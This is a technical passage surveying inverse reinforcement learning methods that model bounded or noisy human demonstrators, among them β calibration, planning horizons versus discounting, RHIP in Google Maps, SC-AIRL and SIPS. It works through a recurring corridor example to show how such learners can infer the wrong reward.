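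The model also treats mistakes as independent given the state and the reward, so making a mistake once doesn't make the same mistake more likely next time. With the fitted β of 0.07, the model gives a probability of less than 1 in 5,000 that the demonstrator goes left on ten consecutive visits to layout A, although the demonstrator does go left all ten times. When the reward is unknown, ten left turns caused by one short horizon count as ten separate pieces of evidence that the large prize is worth little.

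### Fitting β is better than guessing it

The choice of β can still matter. Ghosal and colleagues tested how much using a measured value of β improves the inferred reward. They told the demonstrator which reward to pursue and fitted β to the resulting choices. Then they held β fixed and inferred a different reward, which the learner did not know. They scored each result by regret, so this is evidence about the reward itself and not only about prediction.

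Most of the tests used simulated people in gridworlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The learner received five pieces of feedback for each of four calibration rewards, then five more for the reward it had to infer. When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β did about as well as the true one. The usual default of β = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than that value implies.

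Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain that if someone always chooses the best option, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards at any β. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises, so a learner that assumes a high β soon assigns very little probability to the true reward.

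In the corridor, a cautious learner, one with a low β, approaches the same wrong answer more slowly. Suppose the learner knows that the large prize is worth 10 and starts out thinking that the small one could be worth anything from 0 to 10. It goes left in layout A if its average estimate of the small prize exceeds 7.29. At β = 1, a single observation of each layout raises the estimate from 5 to 7.6, so the learner goes left. At β = 0.07, the same observations barely change the estimate, and the learner correctly goes right. But the best-fitting value of the small prize is 8.65 in both cases, although its true value is 2, so after about 80 observations of each layout, the learner with β = 0.07 goes left too.

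Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases that the learner did not model. Fitting β reduced regret when people discounted the future too steeply or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A learner with an exact model of the bias often did much better than one with a fitted β. For the simulated people who discounted too steeply, distant rewards faded gradually. The experiment did not cover cases like the corridor, where rewards disappear completely at the fourth step.

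One of their results shows especially clearly that a model can fit behaviour well but infer rewards poorly. With a discount factor of 0.1, a Boltzmann model could reproduce the biased behaviour almost exactly, and the fitted β hardly changed from one reward to another. Both findings suggested that the model was sound, but it inferred worse rewards than the exact model of the bias because almost every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well.

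Seven people then did the gridworld task, each giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. To infer each reward, the learner used a β fitted to the same person's feedback on the other four rewards. This lowered regret for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose the type of feedback.

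That last setting qualifies the advice to err on the low side. The value of β also determines which questions seem worth asking. In simulations where people gave poor demonstrations and excellent comparisons, the default β underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and using it to choose questions led to worse inferred rewards. Even when people were equally noisy in both, comparisons were more informative at low β. A demonstrator choosing at random among many routes will often pick one that reveals little about the reward, while a well-chosen comparison leaves out the uninformative options.

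Calibration requires the learner to get someone to pursue a reward that it specifies, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge is harder outside a laboratory. The fitted β must also still hold in the new task. A person who plans only three steps ahead looks perfectly rational in a calibration task with nearby prizes. If the learner carried that high β over to layout A, it would overestimate β there, which is the error that does the most damage.

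### Consistent mistakes

Laidlaw and Dragan changed the assumption that errors are independent. Their Boltzmann policy distribution applies the exponential rule to whole policies instead of individual actions or routes:

P(π) is proportional to exp(β × expected return of π)

The new model assumes that a person draws one policy and keeps to it. Suppose a commuter has taken the longer of two routes to work for four days. The ordinary model, given the commuter's goal of getting to work quickly, still predicts the shorter route on day five. The new model updates its estimate of the commuter's policy from those four days and predicts the longer route.

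Policies are too numerous to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. Training rewarded high returns and variety among the policies. They tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as imitation learning trained on other players' games, although its only human data were the earlier moves in the current game.

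Most of the recorded actions were standing still, which complicates the comparison. With those actions removed, the ordinary model improved but still did worse than the other two. Laidlaw and Dragan also used the models to train a robot partner, which they tested with a program that imitated human players. Training with the new model gave consistently better teamwork than training with the ordinary one.

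All of these tests measured prediction or teamwork with a known reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better prediction to lead to better reward inference, but they left that to future work. In the corridor, reward inference would improve only partly. If every policy is deterministic, one visit to each layout reveals all the learner can find out about the demonstrator's policy there. Repeated left turns then add no further evidence against the large prize, so false confidence stops growing. But the rewards that best explain the policy are still the ones that make it look good, and the ratio inferred from them is still 1.16.

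### Several demonstrators with different faults

Another approach is to pool demonstrators and learn how far to trust each one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) give each demonstrator i their own βᵢ and their own deviation εᵢ from a shared reward r. Demonstrator i then acts noisily on r + εᵢ. The learner estimates r jointly with every βᵢ and εᵢ, and more reliable demonstrators have more influence on the estimate of r.

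Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED on groups of five simulated demonstrators in a gridworld, across 121 combinations of noise and bias. Policies trained on its inferred rewards earned 30.3% more on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL. In the one combination for which they displayed the inferred rewards, the demonstrators had visited one corner too often. Maximum-entropy IRL overvalued that corner, and IRLEED removed most of that error. This comparison is direct evidence about reward accuracy, but they generated the demonstrators with the same equations that IRLEED assumes.

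In harder tasks, they measured only the resulting policy's performance, not the inferred rewards. On two Atari games, using a mix of data from expert programs and human players, IRLEED scored 17% higher than a comparable method that treated all the data alike. They offer no guarantee that the rewards inferred in these tasks are more accurate than standard IRL's.

The method depends on demonstrators having different faults. In the gridworld, each εᵢ came from a distribution centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel out. Errors from limited search don't cancel in this way. If everyone in the corridor looks three steps ahead, everyone undervalues the distant prize, and the learner would attribute this common error to r because nothing marks it as a deviation from a shared reward. A mixture of short-sighted and far-sighted demonstrators would provide more information for separating the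 error from r.

### A separate coefficient for each feature

People can also be careful about one aspect of a task and careless about another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee over a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and forgets to keep it away from a laptop. An ordinary learner infers that the laptop does not matter.

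Their model gives each feature i of a trajectory its own rationality coefficient:

P(trajectory) is proportional to exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ )

Here φᵢ is the amount of the feature, such as distance from the laptop, and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. The behaviour depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ. A low product could mean that the person does not care or was not paying attention, and the learner cannot determine which from more of the same data.

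Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot look for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. The robot names those features and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. For each batch of demonstrations, the learner then gives a high coefficient to the features the person was attending to and a low one to the rest.

In simulation, this usually recovered better rewards than asking about random features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm after hearing that all four features mattered. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is the full range among the test trajectories. Like regret, this score measures a reward's accuracy by its consequences. New demonstrations that followed a named feature raised the score by 0.021 when the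 learner used separate coefficients, but lowered it by 0.017 when it weighted all features equally.

The gain was small, and much of it came from the coefficients. When the learner applied them in every condition, including those where the robot had not named a feature, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the result with people did not depend on its ability to detect neglect.

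Unlike the other repairs, asking changes what the demonstrator considers. In layout A, a question about the large prize could prompt a demonstrator who had overlooked it to turn right. Someone who knew about the prize but could not plan a route that long would still go left. A learner that had just raised its coefficient for the large prize would treat that second left turn as stronger evidence that the person did not want the prize.

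## Short planning horizons and steep discounting

The demonstrator in the corridor ignores every prize more than three steps away, and no amount of Boltzmann noise reproduces that behaviour. A more direct fix is for the learner to model the demonstrator as having a limited view of the future. Much of the IRL literature treats a short planning horizon and a low discount factor as interchangeable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a small discount factor as a short planning horizon. The two can lead to the same choice in one layout and opposite choices in another, so a learner that confuses them may still infer the wrong reward.

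### Four ways to neglect the future

A demonstrator with a hard cutoff adds up the discounted rewards of the next h steps and gives no weight to anything later. If rₖ is the reward k steps ahead, a plan is worth

γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γʰrₕ

The corridor demonstrator has h = 3 and γ = 0.9.

Other demonstrators stop looking after h steps but have some idea of what lies beyond. A chess player does this when judging a position at the end of a line without calculating further. The plan is then worth

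γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γʰrₕ + γʰV̂(sₕ)

where sₕ is the state after h steps and V̂ is an estimate, usually learned from experience, of the value from there on. In layout A, where the small prize is two steps to the left and the large one five steps to the right, the square three steps to the right has a true value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.10. Any estimate above 2.22 is enough to send the demonstrator right. If the estimates are exact, the demonstrator makes the same choice at every h, so the cutoff affects behaviour only through errors in V̂.

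A receding horizon adds a rule about replanning. MacGlashan and Littman (2015), in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, define it by applying the usual recursion a limited number of times:

Qₕ(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γVₕ₋₁(s′) ], with V₀ = 0

Vₕ₋₁(s′) is the highest Qₕ₋₁ of any action in s′. The demonstrator takes the action with the highest Qₕ, then plans h steps ahead again from the state it reaches.

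Replanning can change which prize the planner takes. Suppose the corridor forks two steps to the right, with the small prize one step down a side passage and the large one three steps straight on. From the start, the prizes are three and five steps away, so a three-step planner sees only the small one. If it carries out its whole plan, it takes the small prize. If it replans after every step, it sees the large prize once it reaches the fork and continues straight, because the large prize's discounted value, 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, is higher than the small prize's, 0.9 × 2 = 1.80.

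A demonstrator with a low discount factor plans all the way to the end but gives little weight to distant rewards. It never changes its mind at the fork, because each step forward raises the value of both prizes by the same factor. Kim and colleagues give a short proof that discounting cannot reproduce a cutoff, because discount weights are positive at every delay, while a cutoff's weights are zero beyond h.

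Showing the difference in the corridor requires more layouts than A and B. Layout C puts the small prize three steps to the left and the large one four steps to the right. Layout D puts the small prize one step away and the large one three steps away.

| Layout | Steps to small prize | Steps to large prize | 3-step cutoff, γ = 0.9 | No cutoff, γ = 0.58 | No cutoff, γ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
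| A | 2 | 5 | small | small | small |
| B | 2 | 2 | large | large | large |
| C | 3 | 4 | small | large | small |
| D | 1 | 3 | large | large | small |

With γ = 0.58, the discounter narrowly prefers the small prize in layout A, valuing it at 0.67 and the large prize at 0.66. In layout C, it values the large prize at 1.13 and the small one at 0.39, so it goes right. The three-step planner goes left in C because the large prize is beyond its horizon. A discount factor below 0.2 would match the planner's choice in C, but the discounter would then take the small prize in D.

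Changing the prize values does not let an exponential discounter match the three-step planner, which accepts two extra steps for the large prize in D but refuses one extra step in C. A discounter takes the large prize, L, over the small one, S, if γᵈL is greater than S, where d is the number of extra steps. The choice in D requires γ²L to be greater than S, and the choice in C requires γL to be less than S. These conditions cannot both hold when γ is below 1.

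A learner that has seen only layouts A and B can accidentally infer a more accurate reward by assuming a wrong discount factor. If it assumes γ = 0.58, the demonstrator's choices in those layouts imply that the large prize is worth between 1 and 5.13 times as much as the small one. This range includes the true ratio of 5, whereas the learner that assumed γ = 0.9 ruled out any ratio above 1.37. But if the learner keeps γ = 0.58 and then observes layout C, its upper limit drops to 1.72, and it undervalues the large prize again.

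The distinction also affects what an assistant should do. Fetching the large prize in layout A would help a short-sighted person but could override the preference of someone who discounts steeply and wants a prize soon.

### Ignoring what one will learn

People can be short-sighted about information as well as rewards. *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (Evans and Goodman, 2015) models these two kinds of short-sightedness separately. Its greedy agent plans as if the task ended after a few steps. Its myopic agent counts rewards until the task ends but ignores anything it will learn more than a few steps from now, so it undervalues actions that are useful for the information they provide.

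Suppose someone will eat out on ten evenings. A familiar café is worth 5 each time. A new restaurant has a 0.3 probability of being worth 10 every time and is otherwise worth nothing. Trying the restaurant once and then sticking with the better place is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 45 = 61.5 on average, while ten meals at the café are worth 50. A myopic agent that ignores future learning compares this 50 with the 30 it expects from ten restaurant meals, so it never tries the restaurant. A greedy agent that looks one evening ahead compares 5 with 3 and makes the same choice.

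A learner that knows the odds but assumes full planning would infer that the café is worth at least 8.1 per meal, since trying the restaurant would be worthwhile at any lower value. The learner could find out which limit is responsible by watching the person in layout A, where there is nothing to learn. There, the myopic agent goes right, and a greedy agent with a short enough horizon goes left.

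### Rewards that compensate for the wrong horizon

A learner that watches one demonstrator in one environment may be unable to detect a wrong discount factor, because a change in the reward can make up for it. Yao and colleagues use a construction that shows how. Let r* and γ* be the demonstrator's true reward and discount factor, γ the discount factor that the learner assumes, and V*(s′) the demonstrator's value for the next state. The learner can choose the reward

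r′(s′) = r*(s′) + (γ* − γ)V*(s′)

Then r′(s′) + γV*(s′) equals r*(s′) + γ*V*(s′), so every action has the same value as before. This reward explains the behaviour as well as the true one does, whether the demonstrator is optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

At the street corner, the walker has a discount factor of γ* = 0.9 and can choose between a snack bar worth 4 and an empty street leading to a restaurant worth 10. If the learner assumes γ = 0.5, it can give the empty street a reward of (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4. Turning onto the empty street is then worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which matches its true value to the walker, 0.9 × 10. Because the learner underestimates the walker's foresight, it treats the empty street as rewarding in itself, when the walker values it only as a way to reach the restaurant.

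If the learner instead assumes too little discounting, it can infer a dislike that the demonstrator doesn't have. A walker with γ* = 0.3 turns left because the restaurant is worth only 3 from the corner. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can explain this turn by giving the street a reward of (0.3 − 0.9) × 10 = −6.

Layouts C and D could rule out every discount factor only because the learner assumed that nothing but the two prizes had value and that the prizes' values stayed the same across layouts. A learner that could assign a different reward to every square in every layout could explain those choices too.

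MacGlashan and Littman accept this kind of distortion to make planning faster. Their method assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator whose action values come from Qₕ, and adjusts the reward step by step to make the observed actions more probable. With a very short horizon, the method comes close to imitation learning. A longer horizon makes it better able to plan in unfamiliar situations but requires more computation.

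They tested it on four optimal routes through a 30 × 30 grid. Blue squares were worth 1, squares of three other colours were worth −10, and everything else was worth 0. With a horizon of 45 steps, long enough to reach the goal, the learner's routes hit no obstacles in three new test cases. With a horizon of 6, they hit two obstacles in the first test and one in each of the others, but training took 1.7 seconds instead of 8. A decision tree that imitated the demonstrations hit one obstacle in the first test and four in the second, and never reached the goal in the third.

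The learner with the six-step horizon inferred a reward that rose smoothly towards the goal, much like the value function of a planner that looks further ahead, whereas the true reward was zero almost everywhere. The inferred reward guided a six-step planner reasonably well, but it misdescribes the demonstrator, which gained nothing from being near a blue square. The learners with shorter horizons also had extra features that measured the distance to each colour, which made such a smooth reward easy to represent.

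### One reward and several discount factors

Yao and colleagues look for more information in groups of people who share a goal but differ in patience. One of their examples is an intensive care unit in which some physicians take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. They interpret the aggressive approach as a sign of a lower discount factor. Their learner has to infer the discount factors along with the reward, whereas Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result on two discount factors assumes that the learner knows both.

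One way to extend Ng and Russell's method to several demonstrators is to write a set of optimality inequalities for each and maximise the total margin. This sometimes assigns the same discount factor to demonstrators who behave differently, in which case the only rewards that fit are those that make their different choices equally good.

Yao and colleagues instead propose a method with an outer and an inner search. The outer search selects a discount factor for each demonstrator. A linear program then finds the states in which some reward could make the chosen actions strictly better than the alternatives. A second linear program searches for a reward that keeps every demonstrator optimal and maximizes the smallest margin between chosen and alternative actions in those states, with a penalty for large rewards. The outer search uses the result to select the next set of discount factors. In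 the simplest test, the method found the best discount factors within 100 tries, while testing every combination to two decimal places would have taken about a million.

Yao and colleagues adapt a maximum-entropy method for noisy demonstrators. When the discount factor is known, the usual approach is to maximise the likelihood of the observed actions, giving later actions less weight. They prove that this approach can fail when the learner must also infer the discount factors. The weights then depend on the factors being inferred, so the solution that maximises the weighted likelihood may not reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour.

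Whether the demonstrations contain enough information to identify the reward depends on a system of equations. For demonstrator k, every state s and action a must satisfy

λ log πₖ(a | s) = expected value of [ r(s′) + γₖVₖ(s′) ] − Vₖ(s)

Here λ is the amount of noise, equal to 1/β in the Boltzmann model, and Vₖ is the value function of demonstrator k. For a given set of discount factors, the unknowns are the shared reward of each state and the value of each state to each demonstrator. With 10 states and 4 actions, each additional demonstrator adds 40 equations but only 10 unknowns.

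If the discount factors are wrong, the equations may have no solution, which reveals the mistake. But they may also have a wrong reward as their only solution, apart from an added constant. In the simplest environment Yao and colleagues tested, two demonstrators were too few. Every pair of discount factors they tried had a reward that reproduced both policies, and about 40% of those rewards performed poorly on new tasks. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors had a solution in all three of their environments, one of which resembled the corridor, with a small reward nearby and a large one farther away.

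That analysis used the demonstrators' exact action probabilities. The full algorithms were less precise. In the simplest environment, the linear-programming version estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which ranked the demonstrators correctly but did not match their true values. Yao and colleagues also tested whether the inferred rewards worked in similar new tasks. The average error on their measure was 0.04 or less for five of the six combinations of method and environment, and 0.21 for the sixth.

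These tests are evidence about the reward as well as about prediction, but the simulated demonstrators all discounted exponentially and shared a goal, as the method assumes. Three people who look one, three and five steps along the corridor would not be discounting exponentially. With perfect data, the learner might detect that no discount factors fit. But the version for noisy demonstrators accepts approximate matches, so it could return a set of discount factors anyway.

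### Why a horizon that is too short can help

A short horizon can fit a demonstrator's behavior better even when the demonstrator is not short-sighted. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) finds that a learner with little data can do better by assuming a lower discount factor than the demonstrator's true one, and attributes this to overfitting. With a high discount factor, the learner can explain a few observations with elaborate patterns of distant rewards, many of which lead to bad actions in states it has not observed.

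Their analysis limits how much value the learner can lose, measured by the true reward and the true discount factor γ₀. If the learner uses γ̂, which is no higher than γ₀, and observes N pairs of states and actions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is no more than

2Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ̂)² × √( log(|S||Π| / δ) / 2N ) + Rₘₐₓ(γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| counts the policies that could be optimal under γ̂. The square-root term is the error from inferring a reward from limited data. It decreases with N and increases with γ̂. The rest is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, which disappears when γ̂ reaches γ₀. The best γ̂ can therefore be below γ₀.

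The formula is too loose to show where. With γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 times Rₘₐₓ, but the formula's planning loss is already 90 times Rₘₐₓ at γ̂ = 0.9.

The argument that |Π| grows with γ̂ also depends on which reward functions the learner may consider. If the learner can assign a separate reward to each action in each state, it can make any fixed policy optimal even at γ̂ = 0, so |Π| does not grow. The overfitting explanation is more convincing when rewards depend only on states or on a few features.

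The experiments provide stronger support. Xu and colleagues tested adapted versions of Ng and Russell's method and maximum-entropy IRL in ten random environments of each of four kinds of gridworld. They counted the states in which the inferred policy chose a different action from the demonstrator. With limited data, the count usually fell as the discount factor γ̂ rose, reached its minimum at a γ̂ below 0.99, and then climbed steeply. The learner could find a good γ̂ by cross-validation. It inferred rewards from 80% of the observations under 20 different discount factors and kept the one that best predicted the other 20%. The resulting policies were almost as good as those from a γ̂ chosen with access to the demonstrator's action in every state.

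The benefit comes from the sample size, not from the demonstrator, who planned optimally with γ = 0.99 in every experiment. For Ng and Russell's method, the best γ̂ was high when data were very scarce, because the learner needed foresight to guess what the demonstrator would do in nearby unobserved states. It dropped with a moderate amount of data and rose again with more. A researcher who treated the fitted γ̂ as a measurement of foresight would have described a far-sighted planner as short-sighted. Researchers can check for this error by refitting with more observations of the same person. If the estimated horizon keeps changing, it probably depends at least partly on the amount of data.

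Counting wrong actions also measures how well the learner predicts actions, not how accurate its inferred reward is. That reward may lead to the right actions only with the discount factor used to infer it. In the street-corner example, the learner that assumed γ = 0.5 gave the empty street a reward of 4. If a passage opens from the corner directly to the restaurant, a planner with γ = 0.5 correctly takes it, since the passage is worth 10 and the street route is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. But a planner with the same reward and the true γ of 0.9 values the street route at 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, so it takes the long way round.

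### Route planning in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) uses a planning horizon in yet another sense. It models a traveller who considers many possible routes for the next H road segments and then follows the single best route to the destination. Rewards after the first H segments still count in full, because H only sets where the traveller's choices stop being random.

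Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), starts from the current guess at the reward and uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the best route from every road segment to the destination. The value of that route is the starting value V of the segment. The method then updates the values H times:

V(s) ← log Σ over a of exp( r(s, a) + V(s′) )

The sum gives weight to all the alternatives at each junction, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm counts only the best one. RHIP uses the updated values to assign a probability to each turn in the first H steps, and sends simulated travellers along the best route from there. Finally, it compares the roads that simulated and real travellers used, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference.

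Several older methods are special cases of this model. With H = 0, the traveller always takes the best route. With H = 1, the model is the action-by-action Boltzmann rule, and with no limit on H it becomes maximum-entropy IRL. Engineers like intermediate values of H because the random part is slow to compute and the shortest-path part is fast. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) also uses a moving window for practical reasons, matching demonstrations one stretch at a time in complex, noisy systems.

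Barnes and colleagues found that H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. They suggest that travellers may really consider many routes up to some distance and approximate the rest. The improvement in accuracy was small, however. In nine test cities, with the most flexible reward model, the share of driving routes that the method predicted exactly was

| Demonstrator model | Driving routes predicted exactly |
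|---|---|
| Always the best route (H = 0) | 46.8% |
| Action-by-action Boltzmann (H = 1) | 49.9% |
| RHIP | 50.3% |
| Maximum entropy (no limit on H) | 50.1% |

Barnes and colleagues call RHIP's lead statistically significant, but their threshold is p < 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05. The reward model made a much larger difference. With a simple linear reward, RHIP predicted only 45.5% of driving routes. Its final version, with 360 million reward parameters, matched 15.9% more driving routes worldwide than a baseline of fastest routes adjusted by hand-tuned penalties, and most of that gain cannot be due to the horizon.

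The trips also may not reliably show how far ahead people plan, because the drivers were using the app's navigation mode and the app had probably planned many of the routes.

Nobody knows the travellers' true rewards, and some of the inferred ones clearly aren't preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. The learner gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled out the error. This improved the recommended route, but the reward presumably didn't reflect a preference for that segment. econirl's *RHIP*, which documents a software version of the method, cautions that changing the horizon changes the model of behaviour but does not by itself help to identify the reward.

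### Foresight that depends on the situation

All these models give each demonstrator a single horizon or discount factor. Kim and colleagues let the horizon change from moment to moment, so that someone could look further ahead on an empty road than beside an approaching car. Their method, SC-AIRL, builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a discriminator and an artificial policy against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish a person's actions from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce actions that the discriminator misclassifies as the person's. The discriminator's score for an action also serves as the inferred reward.

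SC-AIRL trains one policy for each of four planning depths, all with the same reward. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in a pedestrian-crossing game, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) in a highway game. The policy with depth h learns from the rewards of the next h steps and its own learned estimate of all later rewards. If these estimates were exact, the depth would make no difference on average.

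After training the reward and the four policies, Kim and colleagues freeze them and fit a router, a small network that gives each depth h a probability p(h | s) in state s. The combined prediction is

π(a | s) = Σ over h of p(h | s) πₕ(a | s)

Kim and colleagues trained the router to maximize the probability of the participants' actions. They also tried training it together with the reward, but this gave worse predictions.

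They fitted the model separately to each of 52 people playing the pedestrian game and 47 playing the highway game, then tested it on maps and traffic scenarios held out from training. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's.

| Model | Pedestrian game | Highway game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
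| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

SC-AIRL predicted participants' actions better than the other methods that infer a reward, but behaviour cloning, which learns to copy actions, did better still. In the highway game, participants did nothing on about 79% of the test steps, so always predicting inaction would be right more often than SC-AIRL. Kim and colleagues also compared the probability that each model gave to the observed actions, which is more informative here. On this measure, SC-AIRL again did better than standard AIRL and worse than behaviour cloning in both games.

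Part of the improvement may have little to do with foresight. In one highway training run, averaging the four policies with equal weights raised accuracy from standard AIRL's 0.624 to 0.688, and the router raised it to 0.720. Equal weighting, which does not match depth to the situation, therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain. Averaging can improve predictions by making them less overconfident, and the router also has the advantage of learning directly from the participants' actions.

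SC-AIRL inferred rewards close to those from standard AIRL, with an average correlation of about 0.75 in the pedestrian game and 0.86 in the highway game. Separate training runs of SC-AIRL correlated with each other at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the planner altered the reward only slightly more than retraining did. We can't tell whether this small change was an improvement, because there is no true human reward to compare with. Kim and colleagues treat the reward as a description of a participant within one game, and do not claim that it is the true reward or that it would apply in a different environment.

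They also tested whether the inferred depths were related to other characteristics of the participants. In the highway game, people who reported more impulsive behaviour showed a larger increase in depth near other vehicles (correlation 0.42 after accounting for their scores). But this measure of depth was only weakly reproducible between training runs. In the pedestrian game, where depth fell near vehicles, the corresponding correlation was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Kim and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by putting the same person under time pressure and seeing whether the inferred depth changes.

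## Models that give the demonstrator a search budget

A planning horizon limits how far ahead a demonstrator looks, while a search budget limits how much it examines before acting. How far a given budget reaches depends on the number of choices at each step. In a corridor, a demonstrator that examines 14 squares can look seven steps in each direction. In a maze where every step opens two new paths, the same budget lets it look only three steps ahead, because 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. A learner that measured a seven-step horizon in the corridor would overestimate how far the demonstrator looks ahead in the maze.

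Models with search budgets also place the randomness in the search rather than the final choice, which changes what a learner should conclude from inconsistent behaviour. Suppose the corridor demonstrator examines the nearest squares on both sides first, and the number it examines varies from trip to trip. In layout A, with the small prize two steps to the left and the large one five steps to the right, the large prize is on the seventh square it examines. On six trips out of ten, it examines four squares, finds only the small prize and goes left. On the other four trips, it examines seven squares, finds both prizes and goes right.

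A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 fits this record by assigning the left turn a reward about 0.4 higher than the right turn, since log(0.6/0.4) is 0.41. An assistant acting on that reward goes left. If the learner instead assumes a nearest-first search, a demonstrator who has found the large prize must already have found the small one. Each right turn is then a choice between two known prizes, which implies that the large one is worth at least 1.37 times as much, and the assistant correctly goes right.

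The learner can distinguish a small search budget from a preference for the small prize only if the demonstrator's effort varies. If the demonstrator examined four squares on every trip, ten left turns would fit both explanations equally well. The learner would also be wrong if the demonstrator's tastes changed from day to day, because the budget model would attribute the six left turns to too little search.

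### A simulated planner that gives up

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modeled the demonstrator as having a search budget in Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which infers the demonstrator's goal while the demonstrator is still acting. SIPS chooses from a short list of goals, such as three gems in a maze. Each goal corresponds to a reward function that rewards only reaching that goal, so identifying the goal is a simple form of reward inference.

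At the centre of SIPS is a simulated demonstrator that plans in bursts. Before each burst it draws a budget, the largest number of states it will examine, from a negative binomial distribution. This is equivalent to continuing with probability q after each state and giving up at the r-th failure to continue. With r = 2, the probability of a budget of n states is

P(n) = (n + 1)(1 − q)²qⁿ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 states. The most likely budget is about half that. About 10% of budgets are below 10 states, and about 4% are 100 or more.

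The simulated demonstrator spends its budget on a noisy version of A*, a standard method for finding short routes. A* gives each state it could examine next a score, f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the cost of getting there and h(s) is a quick estimate of the cost still to come. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score. The noisy version picks state s with a probability proportional to

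exp(−f(s)/τ)

where τ sets the amount of noise. A state that scores one step better than another is about 22,000 times as likely to come next at τ = 0.1, and about 7 times as likely at τ = 0.5. This is the same exponential rule as in the Boltzmann model, but it governs which possibility the demonstrator thinks about, not which action it takes.

The search ends when it reaches the goal or uses up the budget. The demonstrator then follows the route to the last state it selected and plans again only when it gets there or ends up in a state the plan did not cover.

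The estimate h gives the demonstrator a direction when the goal is too far for its search to find. With a hard cutoff of three steps, the corridor demonstrator would have no reason to move if both prizes were four steps away. SIPS's demonstrator would still head for a square that looked closer to its goal. But in the gem mazes, h doesn't account for locked doors, so a square near the gem looks promising even when the demonstrator has no key left to reach it.

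### Following many possible plans

To infer the goal exactly, a learner would have to add up the probabilities of all the plans the demonstrator might have formed for each goal. SIPS approximates this sum with a particle filter, a set of weighted hypotheses that each contain a goal and a simulated plan for reaching it.

When the demonstrator moves, SIPS first runs another burst of simulated planning to extend any hypothetical plan that has run out. It then multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the demonstrator's observed position given the position that hypothesis predicted. The simulated demonstrators follow their plans exactly, but SIPS allows for small errors in observation, so a prediction that is one square off reduces a hypothesis's weight to about 1/3,000 of what it would otherwise be, not to zero. The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of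 the hypotheses that share it.

Once a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, SIPS duplicates them and drops the weak ones. An optional step called rejuvenation can give a hypothesis a new goal close to the demonstrator's current position, or replan from around when the hypothesis stopped matching the demonstrator's route. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found rejuvenation necessary for highly suboptimal and failed plans, but left it out of their accuracy tests because it is hard to tune and can be slow.

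SIPS plans only as far as the demonstrator has moved, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal. The Bayesian IRL baselines had to estimate the value of actions throughout the environment, separately for each goal, before they could interpret the first move.

### How a wasted key reveals the goal

In one of the mazes, the demonstrator wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. It picks up a key that could help it reach any of the three gems, so SIPS's inference remains uncertain. It then walks past the door to the red gem, and SIPS rules out red. The demonstrator needs two more keys from the bottom of the maze to reach the blue gem, but it heads for the first door on the way to the gem without fetching them, uses its only key there, and gets stuck.

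No complete plan for the blue gem starts with opening the first door, but a short search for that gem can easily end just beyond it because h treats the remaining doors as open. Suppose that 40% of the simulated searches for the blue gem lead through this door, compared with 2% of those for the yellow gem. If the two gems were equally likely beforehand, opening the door raises the probability of blue to 0.40/0.42, or 95%. The mistake is strong evidence for the blue gem because someone who wanted the yellow gem would have little reason to make it.

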